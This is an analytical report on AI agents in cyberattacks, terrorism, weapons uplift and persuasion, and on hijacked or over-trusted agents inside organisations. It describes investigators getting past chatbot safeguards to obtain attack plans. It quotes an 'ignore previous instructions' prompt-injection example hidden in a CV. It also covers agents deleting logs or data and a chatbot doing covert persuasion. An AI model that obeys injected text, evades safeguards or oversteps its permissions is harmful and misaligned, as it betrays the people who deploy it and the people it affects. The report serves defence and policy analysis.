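Microsoft reported on 21 October that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX in an attack on ConnectWise, a technology supplier, to reach its customers. It said the group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers. In several cases, the group gained privileged access, the kind of control an administrator has, less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign in which another group based in China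 targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malicious software at nine of them.

The FBI's claim about the ConnectWise attack became less certain between versions of its November alert. One version states that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The version in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which the local news site published six days after the alert's date, refers only to "attempted sign-ins". Microsoft's account matches the weaker wording, so it is safer to say that the attackers tried to sign in to these systems than that they gained access to all of them.

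On 24 November, the NCSC described its own experience of agent-run attacks in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents that involved the frameworks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC gave no figures for the "marked rise" it had seen since September. Defenders who have heard of ARTEX are more likely to look for it and report it, which could explain some of the rise. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the tool did not exist before the summer.

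Other European agencies made similar reports in the same week. Switzerland's cyber agency confirmed its first cases of attacks in which an AI agent had helped with the intrusion, according to Otto, and said that they had affected at least two sectors. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warned of a possible "avalanche" of attacks if autonomous attacks became available "at bargain prices".

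In an alert circulated on 1 December, CISA said it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving the frameworks. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's own staff responded to these incidents, so the alert is direct evidence that the problem exists, but "numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred. The agency did not separate failed attempts from successful break-ins. A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

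Companies that help breach victims have come closest to measuring the increase. They told Reuters, as Greig reports, that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. These companies see only the victims who call them, and their figures cover all breaches, whether or not the attackers used AI. The timing fits the spread of the frameworks but does not prove that they caused the rise.

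The FBI's alert of 5 December, numbered I-120526-PSA, extends its earlier warning about ARTEX to similar tools. The FBI writes that hackers have used agents to speed up several phases of their intrusions, from reconnaissance to data theft. It bases its description of ARTEX attacks on its own investigations and reports it received. It calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks, but the alert includes no count of incidents that would let a reader check this judgement. The alert dates the campaigns to at least October, although the FBI had already traced misuse of ARTEX to August.

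According to PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026), US officials said that hackers affiliated with China were "most likely" behind recent breaches at the CIA and the FBI. "Most likely" is not one of the terms that American intelligence analysts must use to express probability, and it may mean only that the officials thought China more probable than any other suspect. Knowing that the hackers used ARTEX would not establish who they were either, because anyone can obtain a copy.

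### Why agents might change the threat

The argument that agents change the threat has four premises, about speed, scale, cost and skill. Its conclusion is that more attacks will succeed even if none is cleverer than before.

Speed matters because defenders need time to notice an intruder and respond. A security team that checks its alerts every morning has several chances to intervene if an attacker takes a week to get from the first machine to the important data, but may have none if the attacker takes three hours. The evidence that attackers move this quickly is good but selective. The FBI writes that "some intrusions" took less than three hours, which doesn't tell us how long a typical one took. Greig cites Canadian officials who gave the same figure for incidents they had dealt with. But the FBI attributes both its three-hour figure and its account of the ConnectWise attack to the same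 outside source, so some of these reports may describe the same attacks.

Attackers who can reach many targets can succeed even if most of their attempts fail. In the campaign that CrowdStrike described, the agents' operators planted malicious software at fewer than 5% of the organisations they targeted, but they still got into nine. At the same rate of success, a team working by hand that could attack only ten organisations in that time would probably have got into one or none. Agents can also search places that a human attacker might not bother with. The FBI warns that ARTEX is good at finding weaknesses in neglected systems, such as old websites for suppliers, which get less attention from security staff than an organisation's main services.

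Lower costs make more organisations worth attacking. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack on a small firm takes £2,000 of a skilled hacker's time and has a one-in-fifty chance of bringing in £20,000. It brings in £400 on average, so it isn't worth attempting. If an agent can make the same attempt for £20, the firm becomes a profitable target, even though its defences and data haven't changed. The frameworks are free, and the NCSC attributes part of the fall in attackers' costs to cheap open-weight models and illegally resold access to other models.

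The premise about skill has the weakest support. The FBI writes that ARTEX enables people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex attacks on many targets at once, and the Italian agency reached a similar view. But Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, told Otto that criminals were still working out how to run the frameworks. On Russian-language forums, people were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. Groups that Microsoft and CrowdStrike connect to China ran the two largest campaigns with published figures, and such groups already had plenty of skilled hackers.

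For now, the frameworks probably help competent hackers more than beginners. Gray expects this to change if criminals begin selling access to a ready-made service and charging for each use. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, spread more widely after its makers began renting it out. The NCSC predicted in 2025 that skilled criminals would sell AI tools in this way.

### The reply that good security still works

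The agencies that report the attacks also argue that familiar defences can stop them. The NCSC wrote that the attacks it had seen exploited no new weaknesses, and that standard good practice can prevent "nearly everything". CISA agrees that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change hackers' methods or the flaws they target.

CISA's advice overlaps with what the Five Eyes agencies told companies in June about internet exposure, updates and access. CISA also recommends dividing networks into separate parts and using forms of multi-factor authentication that fake login pages cannot defeat. None of these measures depends on the attacker being slow. An agent that has stolen a password still lacks the second proof of identity, however fast it retries the password. If the agent gets into one machine, a divided network limits where it can go next.

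Agent frameworks are also easy to detect because they produce large bursts of activity, which careful human spies usually avoid. The NCSC warned that agents may become harder to detect if developers begin to design for stealth, and the FBI noted that an attack can be over before anyone has acted on the alarm.

The claim that agents exploit only old weaknesses already has at least one apparent exception. Greig reports that Amazon described Chinese hackers who broke into several Asian universities and allegedly used Cairn, another framework, to discover a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Installing updates promptly would not have protected the universities from that flaw, but separate networks and narrow permissions could still have limited the damage.

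More exceptions seem likely. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, which are practice networks for testing hacking ability. AISI had not planted a flaw for the models to find. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The result comes from a test, not an attack, but it weakens any assurance about new weaknesses that is based on one autumn's attacks.

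Some security experts cite the success of ordinary defences in response to much larger fears. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 could take over "the entire internet". *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" in his newsletter. Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, keep its hold or escape the police.

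Martin's objection is a strong argument against a prediction of total collapse, but more ordinary break-ins would still do damage. Another of Johnson's interviewees, the former CISA official Matt Hartman, argued that companies can monitor agents and restrict their permissions. That is sound advice for a company worried about its own agents, but it does not help against a criminal's agent, because the criminal sets that agent's permissions.

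The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The NCSC is on both, since it reported the marked rise and insisted in the same post that nearly all the attacks were preventable. "Preventable" means that a well-run organisation could have stopped the attack. But RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has complained that many serious incidents are still possible because "the fundamentals are not in place".

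### Whether defenders can act fast enough

Software updates are the hardest of the standard measures to speed up. According to Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), CISA issued a directive in June 2026 that cut the deadline for fixing the highest-risk flaws to three days. CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies, so most American organisations have no such deadline. Even a three-day deadline, which would once have been quick, gives little protection if attackers begin using a flaw on the first day. By December, the NCSC was advising organisations to install updates within hours.

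The number of updates is also growing, because AI tools help software companies find old flaws in their products and each discovery leads to an update that customers must install. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates across every kind of software. These updates should eventually make software safer, but in the short run they also help attackers, who can study each one to learn what flaw it fixes and then look for organisations that have not installed it.

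Organisations can have good reasons to delay updates. An update can break a program that a hospital or factory relies on, so careful organisations test it first, and some equipment cannot be switched off during working hours. Other organisations own machines so old that the manufacturer no longer issues updates. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed in this way. Replacing old equipment takes months or years, however urgent the need. After finding agent activity on its own systems, however, the Canadian government said that it might temporarily take some public websites and services offline while it installed fixes.

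Defenders can also gain time by responding automatically once an attack has begun. The FBI recommends that organisations set up their systems to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines without waiting for a person, and have staff review the action afterwards. This would address the three-hour problem. But a false alarm could lock doctors out of patient records, and an attacker who understood the system might set it off on purpose.

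GAO lists a policy option of requiring human approval for important security actions that an AI system initiates, which seems to conflict with automatic response. The two proposals are compatible if the automatic response follows simple rules that people have approved in advance. A rule that disables any account used from two continents within a minute doesn't need AI, and staff can test it before they rely on it. Letting an AI system decide which parts of a hospital network to shut down is riskier, and GAO's option would apply there.

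Britain hopes eventually to use AI for more of its cyber defence. Futurescot describes the NCSC's plan for a "Cyber Shield", which would use frontier models to identify and respond to attacks across the country. CPO Magazine reports that detection will probably come first, that automatic responses to a breach are a much longer-term goal, and that some experts question whether the scheme is feasible. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

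Attackers can use less reliable agents than defenders can. If an agent fails to break into 95 out of 100 organisations, its operator has lost a little money and still has five victims. A defensive agent that wrongly shut down even one organisation in a hundred would be very hard to sell. Better models will help both sides, but defenders need a much lower error rate before they can let an agent act alone.

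The FBI has begun a 90-day campaign called Countershift to help organisations defend against fast intrusions (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*). A large bank can close unnecessary connections and rehearse its response in that time. A small town with one part-time technician will struggle to do the same, and it may depend on outside suppliers for most of its systems. The ConnectWise attack showed the risk of depending on suppliers, because the hackers tried to reach customers through a company those customers had reason to trust. Customers could limit what ConnectWise could do on their systems, but they could not fix the weakness at ConnectWise.

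## Agents in weapons-making, terrorism and influence campaigns

### What uplift means

A computer break-in happens entirely on machines, so an agent can do nearly all of the work, but the other kinds of misuse that agencies warn about depend more on people and physical materials. Officials judge AI's contribution to these by its uplift, which is the extra chance of success it gives a person over other means, such as search engines, books and knowledgeable friends. If 10% of novices can build a working radio with the internet alone, and 25% can with an AI model as well, the model's uplift is 15 percentage points.

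A single case is rarely enough to establish uplift, because someone who asked a chatbot about explosives might have found the same information with a search engine. To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group that attempts the same task without the model. They also need a realistic task, because a model can improve people's written answers without making them any better at building something that works. Ratios can also mislead, since a fivefold increase in the chance of success is alarming if the starting chance was one in ten but much less so if it was one in a million.

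An agent can also provide uplift by doing some of the work that a question-answering model would leave to the person, such as continuing a tedious search for weeks or writing to hundreds of strangers.

### Biological and chemical weapons

AI can help with laboratory work by advising, planning or acting. In home brewing, a chatbot advises when it explains why a batch of beer went sour. A model plans when it draws up a schedule for the next batch and revises it if something goes wrong. An agent acts when it orders the hops and controls the heater.

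A would-be weapons-maker who gets only advice from an AI system must know what to ask and be able to spot a wrong answer. A system that plans reduces the first problem because it can work out which steps are missing, but a person who can't judge the plan may still follow a bad one. To act in the physical world, an agent needs accounts with suppliers, a way to pay, and access to either laboratories that run experiments for customers or equipment that software can control. A person still has to receive the deliveries and handle their contents.

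Suppliers can also defend against misuse by checking who their customers are and refusing suspicious orders, whether a person or an agent placed them. This protection works even when someone has bypassed a model's safeguards or is using an open-weight model that has none.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. Its nerve gas did kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The failed attacks show that information is not the only obstacle to making a weapon, but a patient expert adviser might have helped the cult correct its mistakes.

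The government risk teams at AISI and its American counterpart now treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. Neither the British nor the American scale of probability includes "credible", so the word doesn't indicate how likely the teams think such an attack is.

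In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus with AI models than with the internet alone. This is strong evidence that AI models help non-experts with planning, but weaker evidence that they help them make weapons, because people who can write a feasible plan may not have the skill to carry it out.

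The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Those results do not show that the models would give such help, but a company may reasonably add safeguards without that proof. The American testing centre no longer releases its reports on particular systems, so outsiders have less official evidence about the newest models.

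In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, warned about extremists' "potential use" of AI to develop bioweapons, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. None of these official statements and findings concerns an agent that ordered materials or ran equipment for a weapon, so this danger remains a projection.

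### What terrorists already do with AI

MI5's description of how terrorists use AI broadened within a year. In October 2025, McCallum said that terrorists used AI for propaganda and to study targets, as Holden (2025) reported for Reuters. In his 2026 speech, he also mentioned methods of attack and AI-enabled drones.

Reports of McCallum's 2026 speech differ on whether terrorists are already exploiting AI. In *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, Adler (2026) quotes him as describing terrorists "seeking to exploit AI". In *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, Khanna (2026) reports that they were already exploiting it to improve their ability to attack. The quoted words make a weaker claim, since terrorists can try to exploit AI without succeeding. McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, so MI5 evidently expects to keep working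 on the subject.

Researchers outside government have begun to count terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI. *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, identifies at least eleven in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. It also describes the arrest in Montreal of a teenager whom police suspected of planning a school attack, possibly with help from AI.

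The count shows that plotters use AI, but not that AI made them more dangerous. Chatbots are so common that some plotters would use them just as they use online maps. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because the police are more likely to catch careless plotters, and a record of incriminating questions to a chatbot may help convict them.

Stronger evidence that AI helps an armed group comes from Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 with former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who told Juelich they had begun using AI years earlier. ICCT summarises research from Cambridge, where Juelich works, in which militants described using chatbots to make their explosives more powerful and improve their tactics. The same research found that jihadist groups gave their regional affiliates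 training and guidelines on AI.

These people had direct knowledge of the group, which few researchers have. But an interviewer can't easily check whether a bomb was more powerful because of a chatbot's advice or because its maker had more practice. Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer paper, so Boko Haram evidence that appears in several publications may not be independent.

### The American government's test of chatbots

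In the spring of 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, tried to obtain attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the chatbots gave information for bombings intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two gave information for attacks on the electricity grid. Each produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence*.

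At first, safeguards on all four systems led to refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got round them with well-known techniques. The investigators then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were workable.

GAO said that the information was not new, but that the chatbots had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Saving time can be real uplift, especially for someone who would otherwise give up. But the published summary does not describe a comparison group that worked without AI, so "weeks or months" is better read as an estimate than as a measurement. The investigators also did not go beyond planning, and carrying out the plan would have required materials, practice and a willingness to kill.

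Other testers found more variation between models. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to keep terrorists off the internet, put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, and ICCT reports that a third gave responses the testers considered helpful to terrorists. GAO succeeded with all four systems it tested, perhaps because its investigators kept trying after a refusal, as a determined plotter probably would.

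### What an agent would add to terrorism

The plots that ICCT analysed and the GAO tests both involved chatbots. An agent could go further by collecting information about a target over several weeks, comparing suppliers or keeping up conversations with possible recruits. In a March letter to GAO, a subcommittee chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) argued that agents amplify propaganda and recruitment by "autonomously planning, adapting" and carrying out such work. Agents could plausibly do this, but the cases collected so far do not show terrorists using them this way.

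Agents may matter most in recruitment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies propaganda and recruitment as among the most likely important uses of AI and describes the overall effect as likely to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A small group that could once translate its material into two languages can now produce it in twenty, but it still has to find people willing to listen.

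In the Belfer Center paper, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Juelich try to make fears of a much larger attack easier to test. Their method is a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what caused it. They ask how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. The paper includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the attack might occur.

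This is an improvement on warnings so vague that any outcome would fit them. But predictions about how the first attack will happen can be proved wrong only if there is an attack. Ten years without one would be little evidence of whether the nine were right, although it would count against anyone who had thought an attack imminent. For now, the paper is more useful as a list of mistakes that companies and governments can avoid.

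### How persuasive AI is in a conversation

Influence campaigns try to change what people believe or how they vote. They happen largely online, so an agent could run much of a campaign. Researchers have measured the effects of AI persuasion far more carefully than those of AI-assisted terrorism.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. The team, which included researchers from AISI and Oxford, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. All the human persuaders had a financial incentive to do well, with prizes of up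 to £1,000 for the best in the skilled groups.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual in these experiments was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

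The AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages at a human pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

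In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions later faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no lasting effect on donations.

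In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### How persuasive AI is in everyday use

All these results depend on people having the conversation in the first place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

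In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and people in one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money.

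Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's views vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, secret persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. The open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

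The chatbot seldom had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the conversations in its group, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the subject. That share would probably have been higher if the researchers had not added an economics news story and suggested economic topics partway through.

Lack of exposure is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimated that even people who received the arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation. People whose conversations offered more openings for the arguments received more of them but were no more persuaded. A remark about basic income in a conversation about household bills is probably too brief to persuade as well as a sustained argument, which fits the British finding that volume matters.

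### How the two studies fit together

The studies agree closely where they measure the same thing. In the American experiment, the open conversation moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale, or roughly 12 points out of 100. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of about 13 points. The American figure of 21 percentage points looks larger only because it counts people who switched sides in a hypothetical vote, which can take only a small change of opinion.

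Together, they suggest that AI is very persuasive when people discuss a political subject with it at length, but much less so when the subject has to come up on its own. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting accounted for only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

Participants exposed to the secret arguments were slightly more likely to think the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that told its chatbot to argue harder would risk losing more customers. Outside auditors could also check for such a change by asking the chatbot the same questions every week. But the experiment may understate how persuasive a company's chatbot could be, because it changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a determined company could also train the underlying model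 to be more persuasive.

Neither study tested an agent that starts the conversation. Unlike a chatbot that only responds to users, an agent with social media accounts could write to thousands of people, remember their replies and return to the subject for months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Such an agent would still have to get past platforms' checks on new accounts and persuade unpaid strangers to reply, whereas the participants in both experiments were paid.

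An agent posing as a person would also have to write at a human pace, because producing nearly 300 words in under a second would reveal that it was an AI. Slowing down would remove its advantage over the best debaters. An agent that only matched them would still be a concern, since a campaign could run thousands of such agents at once, far more than the number of champion debaters it could hire.

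### Disinformation and the American assessment

The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 omitted AI-made disinformation. According to Defense One, Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said at the 2024 hearing that Russia was using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine. William Burns, then CIA director, described AI-generated videos from the Arabian Peninsula that were meant to inspire lone attackers.

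Defense One suggested a political explanation. Over the previous two years, the administration and the Republican party had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content, forced universities to end monitoring programmes and closed a State Department office. Gabbard's reference to the president's security strategy does not explain why this subject was not a priority. Doubts about AI's effect on voters might have been a better reason, but the eight-week experiment did not begin until the summer.

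### Ranking the harms by their evidence

The table ranks the three harms by the strength of the public evidence, giving most weight to use outside a laboratory.

| Harm | Observed use | Tests and experiments | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terrorism | At least eleven plots involving AI, and former Boko Haram members' accounts | Four chatbots produced workable attack plans | Agents that scout targets or recruit on their own |
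| 2. Influence campaigns | Reports of campaigns and covert operations using AI, with unknown effects | Large effects from a set conversation, very small ones in everyday use | Agents that hold long conversations with strangers on a large scale |
| 3. Biological and chemical weapons | No case in the official findings discussed here | Non-experts wrote better laboratory plans | An attack, or an agent that orders materials or runs equipment for one |

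Influence campaigns would come first if the ranking were based on measured effects, because they are the only one of the three areas where researchers have run randomized experiments on thousands of people. Nobody can run an equivalent experiment on terrorists. In all three areas, the evidence about chatbots is much stronger than the evidence about agents.

A government shouldn't divide its money according to this ranking alone. A successful biological attack could kill far more people than any of the plots in the first row, so preventing one may deserve more money even though the evidence is weaker. Checks on laboratory suppliers are a good candidate for funding because they would also stop a weapons-maker who had never used AI.

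## Agents hijacked or over-trusted inside an organisation

An agent can also harm the organisation that deployed it, even when its job is as routine as paying suppliers. The agent already has accounts and permissions, so an outsider who can steer it may not need to break in anywhere else. The Five Eyes guidance on AI agents, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026, covers this danger in detail.

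The guidance lists things that could go wrong, but its scenarios are hypothetical and the agencies do not estimate how likely they are. They acknowledge that threat intelligence about agents is still developing. Industry reports focus on people who misuse AI services, so existing lists of threats may leave out some attacks that work only on agents.

### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five classes.

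| Class | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | An intruder in a minor tool can approve payments because the purchasing agent can |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up unsafely | A customer support agent relies on permission checks made at start-up, so an intruder in an add-on can reach customer accounts and then refunds |
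| Behaviour | An agent acts in a way its owner did not expect, with or without an attacker | An agent that installs security updates also deletes the firewall's logs because a user asked it to "clean up" |
| Structure | A fault spreads through the connections between agents and tools | One agent invents an answer, and the agents that depend on it accept the answer as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents jointly approve a wrong payment, and each one's log holds only part of the story |

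A single incident can fall into several classes. The agencies list the update agent incident under behaviour, because the agent carried out a harmful request that sounded innocent. But the agent also had permission to delete the logs, which is a privilege risk, and it took orders from someone outside the privileged IT group, which is a design flaw. An organisation that treated the incident only as bad behaviour might reword the agent's instructions without fixing the other two problems.

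Structural risks are the hardest to find by inspecting one part at a time. In the agencies' scenario, several agents keep passing an unclear task back and forth until the system runs short of computing power. Some agents then fail and produce false information. In these conditions, one agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions to the others.

Attackers can exploit the way agents choose tools. Agents select tools partly by their descriptions, and the agencies note that they more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. An attacker can therefore publish a malicious tool with a name close to that of a real one and a description written to persuade agents. The agencies recommend a list of approved tools, with descriptions in a standard format that avoids persuasive language.

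### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection lets an outsider hijack an agent without stealing a password. In the agencies' example, a phishing email contains instructions that cause the agent monitoring the inbox to download malicious software.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, describes an employer that uses a language model to score whether a CV meets its requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the employer's program joins its own instructions and the CV into one piece of text, and the model may follow the candidate's line as readily as the employer's instructions.

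David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Many websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL. An attacker types a command into a box meant for something like a name, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

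Language models have no equivalent separation. A model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts what should come next. Developers can train it to give priority to the owner's instructions, or mark the outside text as data, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is even weaker, because an attacker can reword the request in endless ways. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. The six agencies recommend filters but say such controls can only "partially mitigate" the risks.

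David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. The argument is based on how today's models work and might not hold for a different kind of model. A company choosing an agent now should still plan as if it were true, which means assuming that anyone who can get text to the agent may be able to use all of its tools.

David C likes the design rule that a model reading material from an outside party should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. This would protect private documents well, but the assistant that moved the dentist's appointment couldn't edit the patient's calendar while acting on the surgery's reply, because the surgery has no right to edit it. A designer could get round this by having the model extract only a date and time from the email. A simple program without AI could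 then check that the slot was free and ask the patient to confirm.

### The confused deputy

Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. A thief without a key can get into a hotel room in the same way, by posing as the guest to a porter who has a master key.

Confused deputies existed long before language models, and programmers can usually fix them by making the program check the requester's permissions. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because a model cannot reliably identify whose request it is carrying out. Prompt injection is one way to exploit this weakness, but the employee who asked the update agent to clean up the firewall logs did not need to hide the request.

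### The purchasing agent, step by step

The agencies illustrate privilege risk with a confused deputy, an agent that an organisation deploys to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers on its own. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and stored contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start.

Least privilege, applied from the start, would have limited the damage. An agent that compares invoices with contracts needs to read the contracts but not change them. It could also prepare payments without being able to release them.

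Over time, the organisation's other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent and trust whatever it does. The agencies recommend giving each agent a separate identity, with its own cryptographic keys and a limited role, and making agents prove who they are whenever they communicate. The others would then trust the purchasing agent only on matters within its role.

Next, an attacker takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses. The organisation had rated the tool low-risk, but the attacker gains the agent's powers through it. Separate identities would help here too. If the tool and the agent each had one, the attacker would gain only the tool's powers. Checking outside components before connecting them would have made the takeover less likely.

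An attacker who sends carefully worded requests to a purchasing agent can get it to alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The agencies recommend checking permissions on every action. But if the system checks only whether the agent may approve payments, the fraudulent payment will pass, because the agent has that right. The system must also establish who asked for the payment and whether they were entitled to it.

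Human approval is the more dependable barrier at this point. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An accounts clerk who telephoned a supplier to confirm its new bank details would probably have uncovered the fraud. But a clerk who had to approve 300 payments a day might stop reading them.

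The organisation is slow to notice the theft because its logs show a trusted agent doing its normal work. With separate identities, the logs could have shown that the requests came from the tool. The agencies also advise preventing agents from writing to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

Once someone notices, the loss depends on how much the organisation can reverse. It can quickly restore the old contracts if it has kept copies, but money that has left the bank may be gone for good. Delaying the first payment to any new account by two days would give staff time to cancel it.

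These remedies bring back some of the manual work the organisation wanted to remove. If a person has to confirm every large payment, the agent saves only the time staff used to spend preparing it. The agencies accept this and tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

### Too much trust without an attacker

An agent with too much access can do damage even if nobody hijacks it. *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes a news story in which an agent's intervention caused a 13-hour disruption to a system for exploring cloud costs at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "a misconfigured role", meaning wrongly set permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result.

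Amazon's explanation fits the agencies' first class of risk, and if it is right, narrower permissions would have prevented the disruption. The agent may still have made a difference. An employee with the same permissions might have hesitated before making such a large change, or might have made it just as quickly.

The article also mentions a December 2025 report that Google's Antigravity, a tool in which agents write software, had deleted everything on a user's hard drive. A recent backup would have made the loss much less serious.

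### Low-risk tasks in high-risk places

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Yet the guidance opens with the statement that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and "support mission-critical capabilities". That statement was still there after an update on 10 September.

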